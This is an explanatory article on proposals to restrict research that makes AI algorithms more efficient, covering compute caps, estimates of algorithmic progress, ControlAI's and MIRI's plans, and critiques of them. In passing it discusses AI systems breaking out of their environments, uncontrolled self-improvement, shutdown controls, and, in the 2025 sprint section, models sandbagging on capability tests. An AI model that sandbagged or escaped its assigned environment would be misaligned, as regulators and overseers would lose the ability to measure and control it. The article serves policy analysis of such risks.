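# Proposals to restrict or ban research that makes AI algorithms more capable

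## How better algorithms weaken limits on computing power

Since 2023 a small number of researchers and campaign groups have proposed that governments restrict or ban research that makes AI algorithms more capable or cheaper to train. They include the campaign group ControlAI, the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They mainly fear that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction.

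Most plans to slow AI would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, rather than restrict research. People who want to restrict research usually support that limit too, but they argue that it weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The strength of this argument depends on how training works and how fast algorithms improve.

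### Training and the FLOP

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the main stage of training, a computer uses the model to predict each next fragment of a word (a token) in enormous quantities of text. It measures the error, known as the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. In post-training, the shorter stages that follow, developers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason at length before it answers.

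The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

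A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round figure for good AI hardware of the mid-2020s, takes about 116 days to do 10²² FLOP. Doing 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes a hundred such chips, and 10²⁶ takes ten thousand, even if they all run constantly.

### Why regulators count computing power

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law requires a developer to report a training run, requires a licence for it, or bans it. A threshold above which runs are banned is called a cap.

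Pistillo and colleagues explain why regulators like to measure training computation. Nobody can train a model without it, and more of it generally produces a more capable model, so the amount is a rough proxy for risk. A number also leaves less to argue about than a judgement of how dangerous a model is, and a developer can estimate it before the run while an inspector can check it afterwards. Cutting-edge runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, so a threshold catches a few large companies and spares universities, small firms and individual researchers. The need for this hardware also makes limits easier to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, relies on governments being able to locate and monitor the chips, because frontier training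 takes thousands of them and they are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain.

President Biden set the first such threshold in October 2023, at 10²⁶ operations, in an executive order that President Trump revoked on taking office. The European Union adopted its own in the AI Act of June 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. These thresholds triggered duties such as reporting and testing but did not cap computing power.

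Estimates of training computation differ in what they include. Most cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training text. Pistillo and colleagues warn that new algorithms could sharply reduce the computation an advanced model needs. They therefore propose using a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, and giving regulators a way to update it.

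### What better algorithms save

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that lets an AI system reach the same ability with less computation, or greater ability with the same computation. A method is twice as efficient as another if it gets the same result with half the FLOP. Researchers often multiply the actual computation by this efficiency gain and call the product "effective compute". A run of 10²⁴ FLOP using methods 100 times more efficient gets the result that used to take 10²⁶ FLOP.

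The transformer is the standard example of an algorithm that reduces the computing power a model needs. Older language models read a passage one word after another. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, and nearly every large language model since has used it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted one statistical formula to 103 transformers and 127 other models, and estimated that an older design would need 7.2 times as much computation to reach the same loss (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). That gain equals nearly two years of progress at the field's usual pace.

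Other savings come from better training methods. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models with too many parameters for the amount of text they trained on. Ho and colleagues estimate that correcting this ratio cuts the computation needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models. This change requires no new chips, and any developer could use it once the result was public.

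### How fast the savings grow

The usual estimate is that algorithmic progress has cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their formula, loss falls as parameters and training text increase, and it also falls each year when both are held fixed. They count this yearly fall as algorithmic progress. They found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training.

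The trend, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold saving in computing power. The team never observed a saving that large, and cautioned that its work does not show that a very small model could match a much larger one by adopting every modern innovation.

A newer estimate, about 6× a year, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, mostly staff of the research institute Epoch AI. The same lead researcher worked on both papers, but the method is different. The team placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability and then assumed a simple relation:

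ability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the ability a developer gains by adding computation without changing its methods, and b is the quality of those methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with the same methods at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

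The estimate of k is weak because it is based on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20×, and the full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×. When the team followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×. They also excluded distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one.

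The highest figures, 16× and 60× a year, come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty. Scher estimated only how quickly the computation needed to match a given ability falls once some model has reached it. He sorted models from 2023 to 2025 into levels by their average score on ten tests, and at each level fitted a trend line to the models that had reached it with the least computation to date. The median rate of decline was 16× a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of which levels were most reliable gave 57×, which he rounded to 60×. For the following year, he expected an overall rate of 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

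These lines are fragile because some pass through only two or three models. One level implies a saving of 30,000× a year because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week after xAI's Grok 3, with far less computation. A week of algorithmic progress is unlikely to explain that difference. A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and one large Llama model. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got 16× for the median and 44× for the weighted average. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress. His own forecast for one test case implied a fall of nearly 13× in a year, fairly close to Scher's 20×.

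The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 3× figure excludes post-training, which has improved a great deal since 2023. The 6× figure covers progress at the frontier, where a developer has no stronger model to learn from. The 16× to 60× range covers followers, who can train on a stronger model's output and already know that the goal is reachable. Scher also scored each reasoning model at its highest setting, so some of the apparent reduction in training computation is computation shifted to when the model is used. Developers also tune newer models to the popular tests, which would inflate any of these rates.

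Better data also accounts for some of the gain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI newsletter post, argues that changes in design alone are unlikely to explain such numbers. At 10× a year, the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would mean a millionfold gain, yet the two designs are not that different. Cleaner and partly artificial training text probably accounts for much of the improvement. The post's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

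The evidence supports little more than "several times a year," and the rate for copying an existing ability is probably higher than 3×.

### A fixed cap over time

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and some dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, 100 times the cap. If better algorithms divide that requirement by r each year, developers could train the ability within the cap after log(100) / log(r) years.

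| Yearly saving | What the rate measures | Years until the ability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 |
| 6× | Frontier models, distilled models excluded | 2.6 |
| 16× | Catching up with an existing model, median | 1.7 |
| 60× | Catching up with an existing model, weighted average | 1.1 |

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that it applies to this particular ability, and neither assumption is safe. An average over many tests may be a poor measure of progress in, for example, designing pathogens. The right row also depends on whether anyone has already built a model with the ability. If so, the catch-up rates are the relevant ones. If not, there is no model to distil, so the slower rates are the better guide, but the starting figure of 10²⁶ is then a guess.

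Scher compared the ordinary abilities of two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and beat the earlier Qwen2.5-72B, which had taken about ten times as much. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

The best reason to expect slower erosion is that a cap may itself slow the improvement of algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small models of an older type, the LSTM, and removed modern components to measure how much computation each saved. At small scale, all the improvements they tested saved less than 10× in total. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run, from 7.9× at an easy loss target to 29× at a harder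 one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they attributed 88% of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with computation: the transformer and a corrected ratio of training text to parameters. They estimated overall progress at about 2.1× a year, which would extend the margin in the example to 6.2 years. They concluded that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because some methods show little benefit until they are tried at scale.

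This is a serious point, but it helps a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP less than it first appears. Gundlach and colleagues found little progress in small runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the cap. They found most of the gains at 2023 computing budgets of around 10²² FLOP, also well below the cap. Developers could therefore keep using nearly everything already discovered, and the cap would hinder only the search for new methods. The findings also require a long extrapolation. As Epoch AI noted, none of the experiments went beyond 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study does not cover post-training. AI systems now do a growing part of AI research, which could push the rate of progress above anything in the table.

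### Lowering the cap, limiting research, or accepting the erosion

One response is to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improve. If they improve 3× a year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² after 4.2 years; at 16× a year, it would have to fall that far in 1.7 years. The rule would stay simple but lose its appeal, because a single good chip can perform 10²² operations in four months. Regulators could no longer look only for large data centers, and the cap would affect the universities and small firms that a high threshold spares.

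Limiting research on better algorithms is one way to keep a cap on computing power effective for longer. MIRI's draft treaty does this, partly because better methods make models at any fixed scale more capable over time. It would also ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring above 10²². Research is difficult to restrict because it doesn't need a data centre and has no unit of measurement like the FLOP. A law therefore has to describe in words which ideas it covers.

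A government can also accept that better algorithms will weaken its limit on computing power. That is reasonable if the limit is only meant to show officials who is training large models, or if the government wants only a few years' delay and has a use for the time. It is harder to defend if the limit is meant to hold until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which may take decades. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists continued algorithmic progress, the spread of hardware and the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the ways governments could lose any ability to restrain AI. He recommends acting early because nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has come.

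Governments that choose to limit research have three main legal tools. A ban makes the activity illegal for everyone. Licensing makes it illegal without permission from an authority, which can refuse, attach conditions or withdraw permission later. The research continues under supervision, but fewer people do it. Classification makes it a crime to disclose certain information, while the work itself stays legal.

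A research ban that people obey slows the discovery of new methods. Classifying research mostly slows developers trailing the leader, who could no longer read about the leader's methods, though they could still learn from its model if they could use it. Classification doesn't stop the leader from building more capable models within the same computing limit. Licensing could slow discovery or slow the trailing developers, depending on what the authority permits and whether licence holders may publish.

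## ControlAI: a falling compute cap, then a ban on AI that improves AI

ControlAI's 2023 draft treaty would have governments lower a cap on computing power as algorithms improve. Its plans from 2024 onward would ban AI systems from improving other AI systems. A human researcher who found and published a way to train a model with less computing power would break neither rule.

### The draft treaty of 2023

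Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote the treaty while at the AI company Conjecture and published it in November 2023 as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Governments that joined would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, a figure Miotti calls the Moratorium Threshold. A company that had already trained such a system would therefore have to give it up.

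A developer using between 10²¹ FLOP, which he calls the Danger Threshold, and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead after showing that it followed safeguards such as outside audits, information security rules and numerical estimates of the risk. A single good chip can perform 10²¹ FLOP in about twelve days, so university groups would have to comply as well as large companies.

The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, no matter how little computation they use. Miotti treats computation as a proxy for what a model can do, and this ban covers models that are more capable than their computation would suggest.

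Miotti defines "algorithmic improvement" as "advancements in artificial intelligence algorithms, methodologies, architectures, or techniques" that either cut the computation, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI or make AI more capable. This definition is broad enough to include the transformer, a better way of cleaning training text, and a way of phrasing prompts that gets better answers from an existing model, so a treaty that banned everything it covers would ban most of machine learning.

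But the term appears only once, in the list of definitions, and not in any of the treaty's obligations. Article III deals with better methods by requiring governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. In that article, they acknowledge that dangerous AI will take less computation over time "due to algorithmic progress and other improvements". The research stays legal, and governments are supposed to adjust the cap to its results.

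The cap does not fall automatically, either. Miotti writes in his summary that the thresholds will need to come down, but the article only obliges governments to hold the review. He gives no formula for setting new thresholds and no voting rule for adopting them. An international agency would eventually adjust the thresholds, but the treaty commits governments only to negotiate in good faith about creating it. International conferences usually decide by consensus, so until the agency existed, one reluctant government could probably block a lower cap.

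If governments lowered the cap as fast as methods improve, within a few years it would cover runs that a single good chip can do. The treaty checks compliance mainly by having governments declare their large concentrations of advanced chips, and those declarations would no longer reveal the violators.

With yearly reviews, developers could also be getting 3 times as much out of the permitted computation just before each meeting as the negotiators had in mind, or 16 times at the median rate for catching up with an existing model. Negotiators could allow for a factor of 3 by setting the cap a little low, but allowing for a factor of 16 would be much harder.

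Even the unit used to measure compute depends on training methods. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train most large models mainly with 16-bit or shorter numbers, which are faster to process. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the computation in a modern training run. A careful drafter could fix this in a sentence, but it shows how a change in training methods can weaken a rule written without that change in mind.

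The cap would still slow research indirectly, because nobody could test an idea in a run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The effect may be small, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most past gains show up in much smaller runs, which the treaty allows with safeguards.

The treaty's rules on sharing information come closest to regulating research results. Civilian developers would have to report "insights about dangerous capabilities" to governments. A company that found a way to give a model a dangerous ability with a hundredth of the usual computation might have to disclose the method. The treaty would still allow the company to use it in a run below the cap, unless the result counted as human-level or otherwise highly dangerous AI.

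Research in countries that stayed out would cause a further problem. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, and a member could leave with six months' notice. Researchers elsewhere could keep improving their methods, and developers in member countries could read their papers. The treaty lets members adopt stricter rules, so a country could restrict research within its own borders, but it would gain little if the same ideas arrived from abroad.

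### A plan for twenty years without superintelligence

In October 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan. It assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction and proposes policies to remove that risk for at least 20 years. In Phase 0, countries pass laws that stop anyone from building AI that people cannot control. In Phase 1, they create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. Phase 2 is for developing the science that would make powerful AI safe.

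The rules that affect research are in Phase 0, which has four conditions:

- No AI system may improve other AI systems.
- No AI system may be capable of breaking out of its environment, meaning the computers and networks that its operators have assigned to it.
- No AI system may be "unbounded". Before developers build or release a system, they must be able to make a robust argument, called a safety case, about what it can and cannot do.
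- Governments must limit the general intelligence of AI systems so that none becomes superhuman at general tasks.

Three of these conditions restrict what an AI system can do, and only the ban on AIs improving AIs restricts how people do AI research. That ban forbids AI systems from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". It therefore doesn't cover algorithm research done by people. A team could invent a successor to the transformer, cut the cost of training tenfold and publish the method, as long as no AI system played a major part.

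ControlAI wants this rule because it fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. It wants this cycle to stay slow enough for people to supervise and understand. It also worries that someone could use AI to find a way around the other limits.

ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a letter to the White House office collecting ideas for an American AI policy, gives the reasoning in more detail. The leading companies have said publicly that they intend to hand much of their research to AI systems once those systems are good enough. ControlAI argues that human researchers would then quickly lose their importance, after which "no country or company will be in control of what happens next".

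The rule would also help a limit on computing power last longer. Any fixed threshold weakens faster if AI systems speed up the search for better methods. With people doing the research themselves, the rate would be closer to that of the past decade.

That rate is still too fast for a 20-year plan with a fixed threshold. ControlAI would require a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An ability that needs 10³⁰ FLOP today, a hundred thousand times the threshold, would fit under it in about ten and a half years at 3× a year, or about fifteen and a half at 2.1× a year, the low estimate from Gundlach and colleagues. Nobody knows whether either rate would hold for that long. But researchers achieved the 3× rate up to 2023 with little help from AI, and the plan would leave that kind of research legal. ControlAI must therefore rely on a regulator that keeps lowering the threshold, or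 on the direct ban on superhuman systems.

### Licences and the regulator

The 2025 letter and ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American legislators, turn these ideas into three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP and would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut the system down. A cloud company or data centre with more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence and would have to track its chips and check who its customers are. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which names the purposes and sectors the product is for.

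ControlAI's limit on computing power became looser between 2023 and 2025. Miotti's treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while the 2025 documents would permit runs ten times that size without a training licence and larger ones with it. The compute licence would not prevent all of these runs, because a facility with slightly less than 10¹⁷ operations a second, about a hundred good chips, would not need one and could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. That run would not need a training licence either, and it could produce a model like the later of the two Alibaba models that Scher compared.

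ControlAI has two answers to this. First, the regulator would supervise developers whose models pass certain tests of general intelligence, as well as those above the computing thresholds. Better algorithms do not weaken these tests the way they weaken a FLOP count. Second, the four prohibitions would also apply to models below the thresholds. ControlAI's brief for the United States would let the regulator act against a small model that improved other models, even if its developer needed no licence to train it.

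Expert boards would set the thresholds and could order developers to shut down dangerous models or applications. Boards suit a falling threshold better than the 2023 treaty's yearly conference, because they can change the number whenever the evidence changes, without waiting for governments to agree. They also give a few officials a great deal of power. A board that followed the 16× estimate would have to cut the training threshold from 10²⁵ to about 6 × 10²³ within a year, and companies planning expensive runs would have little warning.

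*A Narrow Path* proposes harsher enforcement powers. A national regulator, independent of politicians, could stop training runs, close whole projects and permanently revoke licences. It could have teams dismissed and individuals prosecuted, and in extreme cases dissolve a company and auction its assets. The plan also calls for cloud companies to build in ways to shut models down. One reader worried that a company would hesitate to shut down its own profitable system, and suggested giving the regulator control of the switch. The same reader then concluded that this was already the intention, through controls built into the chips, with shutdown by the company as a temporary measure.

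These powers suit an offence that leaves physical evidence. A regulator can find a data centre from its electricity use and chip purchases, and can ask its operator for records of large runs. But a breach of the rule on AIs improving AIs may be just a conversation between an engineer and a chatbot. Large developers run their own models and could log every request their staff make for inspectors to read. But an engineer who uses a freely downloadable model on a private machine leaves no such record.

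### Three test cases

The ban's scope depends on what counts as a "major role". For example, ControlAI would let an AI system write trivial functions and let the programming assistant GitHub Copilot correct typos, but it would ban a language model from training itself by optimising its own parameters.

Typo correction is therefore an easy case. A tool that fixes a misspelled variable name in a training program saves the programmer a few seconds but does not make the resulting model better.

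A parameter-search script is harder to classify. Before a training run, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far to adjust the model's parameters after each error. A search script trains many small models with different hyperparameters to find which settings work best. The code is simple enough that a competent programmer can write it in an afternoon and a language model can write it in a minute. But the settings it finds can make a large difference to the final model. Whether the AI system's role was major depends on whether a regulator judges it by the difficulty of the code, the time saved or the improvement produced.

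These measures can give different results for the same work. Suppose an engineer asks a model for the script, spends ten minutes correcting it, and ends up with the same script she would have written herself in eight hours. The model wrote nearly all of the lines and made her almost fifty times faster, but it contributed no ideas she lacked. ControlAI is concerned with the speed of the research cycle, which suggests measuring the time saved, though that would also catch a lot of routine programming.

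The ban would clearly cover a model that chooses its successor's architecture, training data and settings, and then starts the training run. The case is less clear if the model does most of the research but a person makes the final decision. For example, a model might propose twenty changes to the training method, test each on a small scale and recommend three, which a researcher then approves.

The later documents drop the "major role" test. ControlAI's 2025 letter states that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", and the briefs for the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries repeat this rule. The sentence continues, "particularly those not directly written by humans", where "those" could mean the systems doing the improving or the systems being improved. The new wording gives different results from the "major role" test for the same cases.

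| Case | 2024 rule: no "major role" for AI | 2025 rule: AI should not "improve or develop" other AI |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant corrects typos in a training program | Allowed, as ControlAI's own example | Arguably banned, since the assistant is helping to develop an AI system |
| A model writes a parameter-search script | Unclear | Banned on a literal reading |
| A model designs its successor's training | Banned | Banned |

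The 2025 wording also covers standard training methods. Developers often distil a small model from a larger one. In post-training, many use a reward model, a separate AI system that scores the answers of the model being trained so that a computer can adjust that model towards better ones. In both cases one AI system improves another. A literal ban would end most current post-training, even if people had designed every step. ControlAI probably does not intend this, because it also wants the country to keep the benefits of specialised AI. A statute would have to list such exceptions, though a brief can leave them for later.

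If ControlAI's aim is to keep the cycle slow and supervised, a narrower law could require a person to examine each improvement before the next one begins. That would allow typo correction and probably the search script, but it would ban a model that ran the whole cycle alone. Companies would have an incentive to make the examination a formality, for example by having one researcher approve a hundred changes an hour.

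### The critics of 2024 and ControlAI's reply

In October 2024 a critic argued that the plan should not include the ban on AIs improving AIs, and repeated the argument in the comments on *A Narrow Path*. The critic reasoned that the other conditions already cover many of the dangers, so the ban should be judged only by the protection it adds. It adds protection against an accidental explosion in AI abilities and against malicious people who use AI to build dangerous models faster. The critic considered the likelihood of an explosion controversial and thought other measures would deal better with malicious people.

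The critic also objected to the "major role" threshold itself. A strict reading would forbid the way programmers now ordinarily work, with an AI assistant writing a first draft and a person editing it, while a loose reading would let companies automate most of their research by calling each piece trivial. Companies would have a strong incentive to push for the loose reading, because the rule limits their core work. The critic expected the rule to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, and wanted a less demanding plan built around the other three conditions.

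The boundary objection is strong, but the critic overstates it. Laws often contain words such as "substantial" or "reasonable", and regulators and courts decide what they mean case by case. Nobody needs a precise definition to see that a model running a company's research programme plays a major role. But vagueness is a bigger problem here than in most areas of law. A court can fine a company afterwards for misjudging what a reasonable safety precaution is, but if ControlAI is right about the danger, the harm from a single wrong decision about automated research could be irreversible.

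Arms control agreements avoid some of this trouble by using things inspectors can measure. Nuclear inspectors, for example, treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and design their checks around that quantity. There is no obvious equivalent for measuring how much an AI system contributed to a discovery.

ControlAI replied to the critic under the forum post that the detailed policy applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that a computer found through mathematical optimisation rather than programs that people wrote. In ControlAI's view, *A Narrow Path* therefore covers only a very small part of all AI activity and leaves most harmless software alone.

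Another reader replied that the definition seems to include nearly every useful AI system today. Developers train a chatbot such as ChatGPT by adjusting its parameters with gradient descent, a method of mathematical optimisation, so ChatGPT is a found system. The reader concluded that the policy was still fairly onerous.

This reader was right, and ControlAI's reply also doesn't answer the critic's main question, which was how much help the covered systems may give. The definition only narrows which systems the rule covers. Under it, the rule does not apply to a parameter search if a person writes the script and the script uses only ordinary code, because no found system takes part. But the definition does not settle what happens when a language model writes the script, and a language model does the work in all three test cases.

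Another commenter on *A Narrow Path* argued that its main weakness is that governments cannot easily block progress in algorithms by regulating and monitoring large data centres, because much of that progress happens outside them. The plan does little about human researchers who make small training runs more powerful. This objection conflicts with the other one, because people who fear cheap and capable models will want broader limits on research, while people who want a plan that legislators might pass will want to drop the limits it has.

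Which objection matters more depends largely on how much of the research AI systems do. If people still make most of the discoveries, the ban on AIs improving AIs leaves the main source of algorithmic progress alone. If AI systems do most of the work, the ban severely limits all AI research and costs the companies much more. AI systems have taken on more of this work since 2024, which makes the ban more relevant and harder to pass.

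### The 2025 sprint and the problem of China

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited people to look for flaws in *A Narrow Path*. One entry, Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), proposed changes to the Phase 0 policies. It concluded that even with these changes the policies could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence, but that they would leave the world better prepared for it.

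A reviewer singled out two of the problems the entry had raised: states would have too little reason to join the treaty, and models might sandbag, performing worse on a test than they could. Sandbagging matters a great deal for a plan that leaves human algorithm research legal, because as better methods weaken the computing thresholds, the regulator has to depend more on tests of ability. If a model or its developer can hide an ability, the regulator loses both checks.

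Another participant examined how the plan would work in China, beginning with the independent regulator. Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party and the central government, and often under pressure from local officials and companies. The participant expected a regulator to make small concessions at first, such as overlooking an under-reported training run, and eventually to tolerate a project that aims at superintelligence.

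Local governments make this worse, because officials gain from growth and prestige and may protect a successful AI company. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Enforcement improved only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

The analysis also describes how a company might evade the licences by training several models, each below the threshold, on chips that the regulator does not know about, and later merging them into a more capable system. The merging is speculative because combining separate models is not a reliable substitute for one large training run. Its other examples are more convincing. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 nearly matched the performance of much larger Western models with far less training computation. Some models also gain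 ability by using more computation on each answer, which a limit on training does not count.

Finally, a government that depends on foreign chips has a reason to comply, but would lose that reason once it could make enough of its own. The author expected this to be the hardest problem for any ambitious AI treaty, and noted that the United States could have just as little reason to sign.

The author proposed relying less on regulators' independence and more on their competence and on outside checks. In China's civil nuclear industry, the regulators belong to ministries under the Party, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also visit the plants. The author suggested a similar arrangement for AI, perhaps with help from the existing Party committees inside technology companies. Incentives such as access to advanced chips would have to be in the treaty from the beginning.

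This remedy suits computing power much better than research. A foreign inspector can count the chips in a building, but to check that no AI system played a major role in a discovery, the inspector would need access to a company's internal messages, code and experiments, which are its most valuable secrets. A state that suspected the inspectors of spying would have a good reason to refuse. The air pollution case is also discouraging, because officials there falsified readings of something that instruments can measure directly, and the rule on AIs improving AIs has no such readings to check.

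ControlAI helped run the sprint, and one of its staff commented on a draft of the China analysis. The organisation had already begun *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a campaign to present its policies to legislators country by country. It has written draft bills for Britain and the United States as part of the campaign.

### Prohibiting superintelligence itself

By 2026 ControlAI was arguing mainly for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour set out this position in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* soon after Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos. They reject both a ban on building new data centres and rapid development with little regulation, two policies that had gained support in the United States. They want international agreements that prohibit superintelligence everywhere and regulate and monitor its "precursors".

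Algorithm research is one of ControlAI's main arguments against the data centre ban. If companies cannot build new facilities, ControlAI expects them to put more money and talent into improving algorithms, which would let existing data centres run increasingly powerful models. It considers these improvements about as important to AI progress as larger training runs. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-2. According to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, GPT-2 may have cost around $43,000 to train originally, and an equivalent model now costs about $73.

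That is a nearly 600-fold fall, which Leahy and Alfour describe as a gain in training efficiency. But the figures are prices, so they also reflect cheaper and faster chips. The fall averages about 2.5× a year over the roughly seven years since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. This is slower than the usual estimate of 3× a year for algorithms alone, though a small old model may be a poor guide to savings on the largest ones. The example supports the claim that a data centre ban would leave an important route open, but it does not show that better algorithms alone could get a company to superintelligence.

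The authors also object that American companies regularly publish key techniques in research papers, and that trained employees leave to work for Chinese competitors. By comparison, they write, the government would never allow the defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin to publish critical details of the F-35 fighter. They also object that AI companies do not require security clearances or follow the security rules that apply to arms exporters. These complaints concern national security as much as extinction. Keeping a method secret could slow China's developers, but the method could still help an American company build superintelligence.

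ControlAI's position still covers algorithm research, because Leahy and Alfour define precursors to include "all the tools, technologies, techniques, equipment and resources" critical to developing superintelligence. More efficient training methods are techniques, so the agreements Leahy and Alfour want would presumably regulate and monitor them. They then discuss only two precursors, computing power and existing AI systems. They do not explain what monitoring a technique would involve, and they do not repeat the earlier proposed ban on AIs improving AIs.

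The penalties ControlAI suggests also do not target research. Countries that build data centres above a certain size could face export controls. Those that automate too much of their economy, or connect general-purpose AI to their military command, could face sanctions, tariffs or trade embargoes. ControlAI writes that countries have a legitimate right to defend themselves against those that pursue superintelligence. A country that halved the cost of training every few months would trigger none of these measures unless it was also trying to build superintelligence.

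The 2026 essay also differs from the 2025 documents on whether a country should act alone. In 2025, ControlAI urged the United States to create a regulator and enforce the four prohibitions before seeking international agreements. Leahy and Alfour still think a country should ban superintelligence on its own if necessary, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. But they argue that the United States would be weakened if it alone banned any strategically useful precursor, since precursors have military, scientific and commercial uses. They want agreements on precursors to take effect only when enough countries have joined. An AI system that does AI research, short of superintelligence, looks like a precursor under their definition. If so, the essay would not support an American ban on AIs improving AIs before other countries agreed to one, although it allows licensing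 and supervision.

This order makes sense if the main fear is that a rival will take the lead. It fits less well with ControlAI's warning that automated research could cause a loss of control inside the company or country that starts it. If that can happen before the research produces superintelligence, waiting for other countries could be as dangerous as going ahead.

Leahy and Alfour define superintelligence as AI powerful enough to outsmart and outcompete humanity. An inspector cannot safely wait until a system does that, so a ban on superintelligence also needs rules that stop people at an earlier stage. For computing power, Leahy and Alfour can point to chips and data centres as things to regulate. For algorithms, they identify the danger and criticise the companies for publishing, but do not ask governments to forbid it.

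## Yudkowsky and Soares: the call to stop publishing efficiency research

Unlike ControlAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop researchers from publishing more efficient methods. Clara Collier writes in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, that in 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI, at first to build a superintelligence. He soon came to fear superintelligence. Soares is now MIRI's president. In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to respond to better algorithms by lowering a limit on computing power, but by 2025 he and Soares wanted them to make publishing those algorithms illegal.

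### From a falling ceiling to a ban on publishing

In a 2023 article for TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down the large computer farms that produce the most powerful AIs and to stop all large training runs. He proposed a ceiling on training computation that would fall over time "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms" and would also apply to governments and militaries. He wrote that he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, but would drop this exception if it complicated the rule.

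Under these demands, a researcher could still discover and publish a way to train a model with less computing power, and the ceiling on computing power would then be lowered for everyone. Miotti's treaty took the same approach later that year. The weakness of both plans is that the ceiling must keep falling until it reaches the power of computers that ordinary people own.

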